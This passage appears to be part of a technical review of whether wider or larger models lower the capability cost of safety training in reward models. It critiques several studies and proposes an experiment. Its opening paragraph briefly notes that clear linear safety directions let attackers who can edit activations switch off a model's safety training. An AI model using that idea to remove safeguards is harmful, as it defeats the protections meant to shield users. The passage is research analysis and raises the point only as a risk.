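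The assumption of linear directions may hold better in wide models. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) found that wider models represent an abstract concept more clearly as a single direction, though it showed this for emotion, not safety. It also warns that clear directions make it easier for attackers who can change a model's activations to switch off its safety training. Extra width might therefore make safety easier both to add and to remove.

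### Dividing benchmark scores by width

Amin (2026) claims in *Lying Is Just a Phase* that width removes the tax. The study compared 63 pretrained models from 16 families on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. In the Pythia family (eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters), higher HellaSwag scores went with lower TruthfulQA scores, with a correlation of −0.989. When Amin divided every score by the model's width, the correlation became +0.963. It also turned positive in the four other families tested. Amin concludes that the alignment tax is "a projection artifact" that appears only when researchers ignore width.

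These models had no alignment training, so the comparison can't measure an alignment tax in the usual sense. The division by width is a more serious problem, which three invented models with widths of 1, 2 and 4 can illustrate.

| Width | Score A | Score B | A ÷ width | B ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 48 | 27.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 60 | 46 | 15 | 11.5 |

Score A rises as score B falls, with a correlation of −1. After the division, both scores fall steeply and their correlation is above +0.99, even though the models have not changed. The divided scores mostly reflect the width, so two unrelated scores would give nearly the same result.

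The same thing must happen in Pythia, whose widest model is ten times as wide as its narrowest. Guessing on HellaSwag gives 25 percent, so accuracy can't rise much more than fourfold, and the divided score must fall overall. The arithmetic would produce a positive correlation in all five families whether or not width helps. A better test would compare models with the same number of parameters but different widths.

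Amin acknowledges that dividing by width can create a spurious positive correlation, and offers a second test that measures the cosine similarity between a model's average internal states on reasoning prompts and on truthfulness prompts. In Pythia-1B, the similarity fell from 0.725 to 0.639 when the states passed through the output projection, the final matrix that turns them into next-token predictions. A wider projection raised it to 0.805. Amin takes this as evidence that a narrow output layer forces reasoning and truthfulness to compete.

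This test avoids the division, but its results don't fit the explanation well. The two abilities supposedly compete in Pythia-410M too, yet its output projection raised the similarity by about 0.15, so the bottleneck is missing from a model that should have it. Similar average states also don't show that improving one ability would improve the other.

Even if Amin is right about the output projection, the finding wouldn't carry over directly to reward models, which have a reward head in place of that layer. Width also isn't the only factor in Amin's account. The Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin describes as trained on carefully selected data, showed no competition between the two abilities at any size tested.

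### Reward models on larger backbones

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, uses RewardBench to compare reward models trained from several backbones on the same 82,000 preference pairs. The pairs cover general helpfulness, science, code and several languages.

| Backbone | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.65 | 85.09 | 90.54 | 95.64 |
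| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.93 | 87.72 | 91.62 | 96.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 96.37 | 89.04 | 91.76 | 97.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 98.60 | 89.69 | 93.92 | 98.40 |

The Safety score rose by 3.4 points from the smallest backbone to the largest, and the average of the other three sections rose by 3.1. But none of these reward models went through a separate stage of safety training, so the comparison can't show whether the larger ones would have lost less general capability from it. Shi and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter reward model judged safety better than a 1-billion-parameter one, but their results have the same limitation.

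Comparing scores from before and after safety training could also mislead, because a larger model probably starts with wider margins. Suppose training lowers the margin on every algebra pair by 1. A model whose margins were mostly around 3 would still rank nearly all the pairs correctly, while a model whose margins were mostly below 1 would rank many of them incorrectly. The larger model would seem to have a smaller alignment tax, even though both models' margins fell by the same amount.

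Size may also help for a reason unrelated to redundancy. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that smaller reward models' scores depended more on an answer's style and less on its overall quality. A small backbone might therefore learn from safety data to favor anything worded like a refusal, while a large one might learn what makes a request harmful.

RLHF with the researchers' 72-billion-parameter reward model still lowered some of the smaller policies' scores. Mathematics and coding scores rose, but the IFEval score fell from 66.3 to 45.5 for the dedicated 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 69.8 to 56.2 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger policy lost less, as Bai and colleagues' results would suggest, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. The researchers partly blame the reward, which favoured qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions, and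 extra capacity in either model would not have removed that conflict.

Width also explains little of the difference between the reward models in the table, because all of them were built from versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same architecture and width. They come from *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, in which Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, on the same small preference dataset and separately examined how a backbone's earlier training affects the result.

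| Backbone | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

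What a backbone has already learned evidently matters a great deal. Instruction-tuned versions scored about 20 points higher on Safety than the pretrained version at the same width. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters in *Nemotron-Cascade* produced a far smaller gain, though the two studies used different training data and *Nemotron-Cascade* started from instruction-tuned models.

The three Tulu rows also show something like an alignment tax on the backbone. Training after supervised fine-tuning made Tulu a worse starting point for a reward model, by 4 points on average and 7.3 on Reasoning. Ahrabian and colleagues found this surprising because the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. They had intermediate versions of only one model, so this result may not be typical.

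*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) comes closer to the right experiment because one of its four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, was a safety dataset. The researchers used it to train reward models on backbones with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In their main comparison, it gave the best Safety scores of the four datasets at every amount of data they tried. However, the three backbones came from different model families, and the researchers didn't compare any reward model before and after safety training.

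They also tested how much wrong labels reduced the reward models' accuracy. With 30 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped, the two smaller models kept 93 and 94 percent of their best accuracy, but the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model kept only 85 percent. This doesn't suggest that larger backbones are more robust. However, wrong labels are different from damage to an ability, and these percentages make weak models look better than they are. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so a model whose best accuracy is 62.5 percent would keep 80 percent of it by guessing.

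Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels mostly pushed the reward models' probabilities towards 50 percent without reversing their choices. If a model had duplicate copies of an ability, we would also expect its margins to shrink while its accuracy stayed stable. Because noisy labels produced the same pattern here, as politeness training did in Puri and Prakash's study, margins alone can't show that a model has such copies.

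### Measuring redundancy and the tax together

A brief literature search found no study that trains safety reward models on several backbones with the same data and measures redundancy directly. The experiment would be fairly simple to design, and the Qwen2.5 family would suit it because it has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models have the same width, 5,120, so comparing them would help separate the effect of width from that of parameter count.

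The researchers would first train an ordinary reward model at each size on the same general preference pairs. They would measure unused room by estimating the safety direction and a direction for each skill, then recording the signed cosines between them. They could measure duplication by finding the direction in h that best separates correct from incorrect algebra, deleting it, refitting the reward head, and repeating. A model that still judges algebra well after 20 deletions has more copies of that ability than one that fails after 3.

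One copy of each reward model would then train on safety pairs and a second copy, the control, on the same number of additional general pairs. Models of different sizes should be compared at an equal gain in safety, because a larger model may learn more from the same data. Odds are a fairer measure of that gain than percentage points, since larger models start closer to 100 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent roughly doubles the odds of a correct choice, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The same improvement in odds would take a model from 94 to about 97 percent. The safety test should also include harmless requests.

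The experiment should report results separately for Chat Hard, Reasoning and other general sections, giving both accuracy and margins divided by their standard deviation. Each version also needs several training runs, because Malik and colleagues' scores differed by about 1 point between similar runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the average of n runs has a standard error of 1/√n points. Comparing the tax at two sizes involves four averages, so the standard error of the comparison is 2/√n points. That is 1 point with four runs of each version and half a point with sixteen, so the experiment could easily miss a small effect.

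If the capability loss shrank as width increased, and the signed cosines predicted which skills would decline, unused directions would be the best explanation. If the number of deletions a skill could withstand predicted its decline instead, duplication would be more likely. If larger backbones lost less capability but neither measure predicted which skills would decline, the cause might be that larger models represent more accurately what makes a request harmful. A developer could then try to get the same benefit in a small model by improving the safety data.
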